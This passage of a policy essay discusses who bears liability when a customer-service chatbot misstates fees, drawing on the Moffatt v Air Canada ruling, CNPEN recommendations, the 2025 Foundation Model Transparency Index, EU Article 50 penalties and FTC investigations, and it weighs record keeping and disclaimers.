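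The first shouldn't succeed. A company that replaces an employee with a chatbot saves a salary, and it would be odd for the company to also escape responsibility for what the chatbot tells customers. Rivers also decided the case without knowing why the chatbot had given the wrong answer.

The test also depends on negligence, which is a more serious weakness for customers. If the bank had tested Léa thoroughly and it still gave one wrong answer in 100,000, the bank could argue that it had taken reasonable care, and the customer would lose her €80 through no fault of her own. A stricter rule would make the bank honour whatever Léa states about the bank's own fees and products, unless the customer tricked Léa. The cost would fall on the party that can reduce errors.

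### Paying the customer and dividing the loss

CNPEN's case-by-case approach works better if the question of who pays the customer is kept apart from the question of who bears the loss in the end. The bank should pay her, since it chose to use Léa and she is its customer. It can then try to recover the money from whoever caused the mistake. A fair division might look like this:

| What went wrong | Who should bear the loss | Evidence needed |
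|---|---|---|
| The bank's table of fees was out of date | Bank | The table as it stood that day |
| The system prompt told Léa to call the deposit "flexible" | Bank | The prompt |
| The model misread a correct table, and the developer knew of the weakness but told nobody | Developer | The developer's test results |
| The same, but the developer had warned the bank | Bank | The warning |
| The developer replaced the model without notice, and the new version made the mistake | Developer | The version that ran and the date of the change |
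| The customer tricked Léa into promising free withdrawals | Customer | The conversation |

The companies' contracts may divide the loss differently, and a small bank probably can't negotiate much with the developer of a popular model. This is another reason to keep the customer out of their dispute.

### Keeping the evidence

Moffatt had taken a screenshot, which served as the evidence of what the chatbot had written. Few people think to take one, and a screenshot cannot record a phone call. A company could solve this by offering every customer a copy of the conversation when it ends.

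The company needs its own records too. CNPEN's fourth design principle, on traceability, calls for such records to be open to auditors and courts, despite the tension with data protection. The committee suggests that regulation may have to set the exact terms. It is particularly concerned about conversations with vulnerable people, because the logs can contain sensitive information. It wants legal and ethical rules for all data from chatbot conversations, modelled on those for health data.

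Most of the evidence in the table contains nothing about the customer, so the bank can keep old prompts, fee tables and model version numbers for years without affecting anybody's privacy. The conflict is limited to the conversation itself and any account details or stored notes that the software added to it.

How long a company needs to keep chatbot conversations depends on how long disputes take. Fifteen months passed between Moffatt's chat and the ruling, so a company that deleted everything after 30 days would have had no record of the chat to show the tribunal. The bank could keep each conversation until the customer's deadline to complain has passed, and longer only if someone complains about it.

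The bank could also give the customer the only copy and keep a digital fingerprint, a short code that software calculates from the text and that changes if a single letter does. If she later produced her copy, the bank could recalculate the code to check that the text was genuine. This protects her privacy well, but she has to look after the file, and the bank can no longer find other customers who received the same wrong answer. Air Canada told Moffatt that it had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, but Rivers doesn't mention any search for other passengers who had read the same sentence. Such a search would take minutes if the company had saved the conversations, and people may otherwise never learn that it owes them money.

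Detailed records also let outsiders find mistakes. Rivers listed every fare, tax and charge in the ruling, and anyone who adds them up will find two $10 errors, which left Moffatt $20 short.

### When the user is an employee

Companies also use chatbots to assign tasks, track projects, remind teams of procedures and train staff. According to CNPEN, it is hard to determine who controls such a chatbot and who is responsible for what it says. CNPEN's tenth recommendation is that manufacturers plan control and audit mechanisms that make responsibility easier to attribute when a workplace chatbot works or fails, and that they study the chatbot's unintended effects.

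Suppose a clerk at the bank asks an in-house chatbot about early withdrawals, gets the same wrong answer and repeats it to a customer. Little changes for the customer, since the bank has to answer for its clerk. But the clerk may get the blame, because her manager can say that she should have checked. With a log, she could defend herself by showing that she asked a sensible question and passed on the reply.

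The log would also show her manager how often she asks for help and what she doesn't know. A bank that keeps it to settle who is responsible should therefore restrict who can open it and shouldn't use it to rate staff. CNPEN similarly wants companies to respect workers' rights by declaring the purposes and internal procedures for workplace chatbots. But the recommendation itself addresses only the manufacturer, who can build the log but doesn't decide whom the bank disciplines.

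### What developers publish

The bank can't warn customers about a weakness nobody told it about. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the best measure of how much developers publish. The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13 on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The indicators cover what went into a company's main model, the model itself, and how people use it. Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources, with some help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then contest their scores, which rose by almost ten points on average.

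The final average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36. The individual items are more useful to a bank than the totals:

| What a bank might want from a developer | Companies that publish it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Terms of use | 13 |
| A log of changes to the model | 13 |
| Results of tests of the model's abilities | 12 |
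| The risks it considered | 9 |
| Results of tests for risks, published at release | 4 |
| Evidence of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| The code and prompts needed to repeat the ability tests | 2 |
| How far the training text overlaps with the test questions | 0 |

The last row undermines the third because, if the test questions were in the training text, the model may have memorised the answers, and the bank could learn little from a high score about how Léa will handle a new question. Amazon, Meta, Mistral and xAI are also among the companies that publish no protocol for numbering and retiring versions of a model, which makes it harder for the bank to be sure which version it is using.

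The average fell from 58 in 2024, but this doesn't prove that companies became more secretive. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that only nine indicators stayed the same, and many of the new ones are stricter. The number of companies that prepared their own reports also halved, and companies that do so tend to score higher.

The totals have other limits as a guide for the bank. Water use counts for as much as risk tests, and the models scored, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4, are no longer current. The index also measures mainly what companies make public, but a large customer may learn more under a contract. Developers that depend on business customers seem to disclose more. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points as the others for disclosing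 what went into their models. Four companies are a small sample, but the bank could sensibly make disclosure a condition of buying.

Developers also depend on deployers to learn how people use their models. Wan and colleagues report that IBM and Writer lack important usage information from deployers. If Léa keeps misreading the fee table, the developer may never find out unless the bank reports it.

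### Fines, complaints and subpoenas

According to the European Commission, national market surveillance authorities enforce most of Article 50 in the EU. The Commission's AI Office is responsible when the same company provides both the model and the chatbot, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. A national authority would supervise Léa if the bank built it on another company's model. The authorities can act on their own initiative or on a complaint, and the complainant doesn't have to be a victim.

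A company that breaks Article 50 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A bank with a turnover of €2 billion could pay up to €60 million for failing to tell people that the chatbot Léa is a machine, while a small chatbot firm with a turnover of €4 million could pay at most €120,000. When setting a fine, authorities also consider how serious the breach was, whether the company intended it and how far it cooperated.

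These are large sums for a missing notice, but none of the money goes to the customer. Article 50(1) also requires only that she be told she is talking to a machine. If Léa identifies itself as a machine but misstates the withdrawal fee, the bank hasn't broken that rule, and the customer has to bring her own claim, as Moffatt did.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies under its general powers to protect consumers. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) relays reports that the agency opened the investigation in the summer and is examining allegations of unfair or deceptive acts. In October the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* says the agency reportedly wants documents on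 safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October.

The agency hasn't said publicly what conduct it is examining, and an investigation doesn't show that either company did anything wrong. But a law against deception can make voluntary disclosure more meaningful, because once a company has published a privacy policy, investigators can compare it with what the company did.

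### When a warning protects the company

Critics can fairly object that disclosure sometimes protects companies at their users' expense. The bank puts "Léa can make mistakes. Check important information" under the chat window, and when the customer complains about her €80, it replies that it warned her. A notice that cost the bank almost nothing lets it blame its own mistake on her failure to check.

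The objection has some legal force. Moffatt won partly because relying on the chatbot was reasonable. If the reply had included a prominent warning to confirm all fares with an employee, Air Canada could have argued much more convincingly that relying on it was unreasonable. After the ruling, Business Law Today advised companies to "warn consumers of any limitations" and to train the system to be accurate.

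All 13 companies in the index publish terms of use, which Wan and colleagues say can help the companies defend themselves in court. Only four publish the results of risk tests when they release a model, and the researchers point out that reporting risks could expose companies to lawsuits.

However, this is a reason to stop companies from substituting notices for care, not a reason to abolish notices. Rivers ruled that the link to the correct page did not excuse Air Canada, and the time involved supports that decision. The airline could have corrected the sentence once. If a thousand passengers a month each took five minutes to check it instead, that would total about 83 hours a month, and most of them would be checking in the week of a death.

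A warning should therefore not protect a company that gets its own fares or fees wrong. It should count for more when only the user knows the relevant fact. If Léa had correctly explained the withdrawal fee and asked the customer whether she might need the money early, and the customer had not mentioned that her job was insecure, the bank would have a much better case for keeping the €80.

Specific warnings also give a company less legal protection than general ones. A bank that writes "Léa often gets withdrawal fees wrong" has admitted that it knew about the errors, and the customer's lawyer will ask why it let Léa answer such questions at all. This may be another reason companies prefer general warnings.

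Without any disclosure, the customer might not know that a machine had advised her, and she would have no record of what it wrote. The most useful disclosures for her complaint are a copy of the conversation and the name of the office responsible for it. Neither requires her to check Léa's work. The bank could provide both in a line under the chat window: "We stand by what Léa tells you about our fees. Click here to save this conversation or make a complaint."
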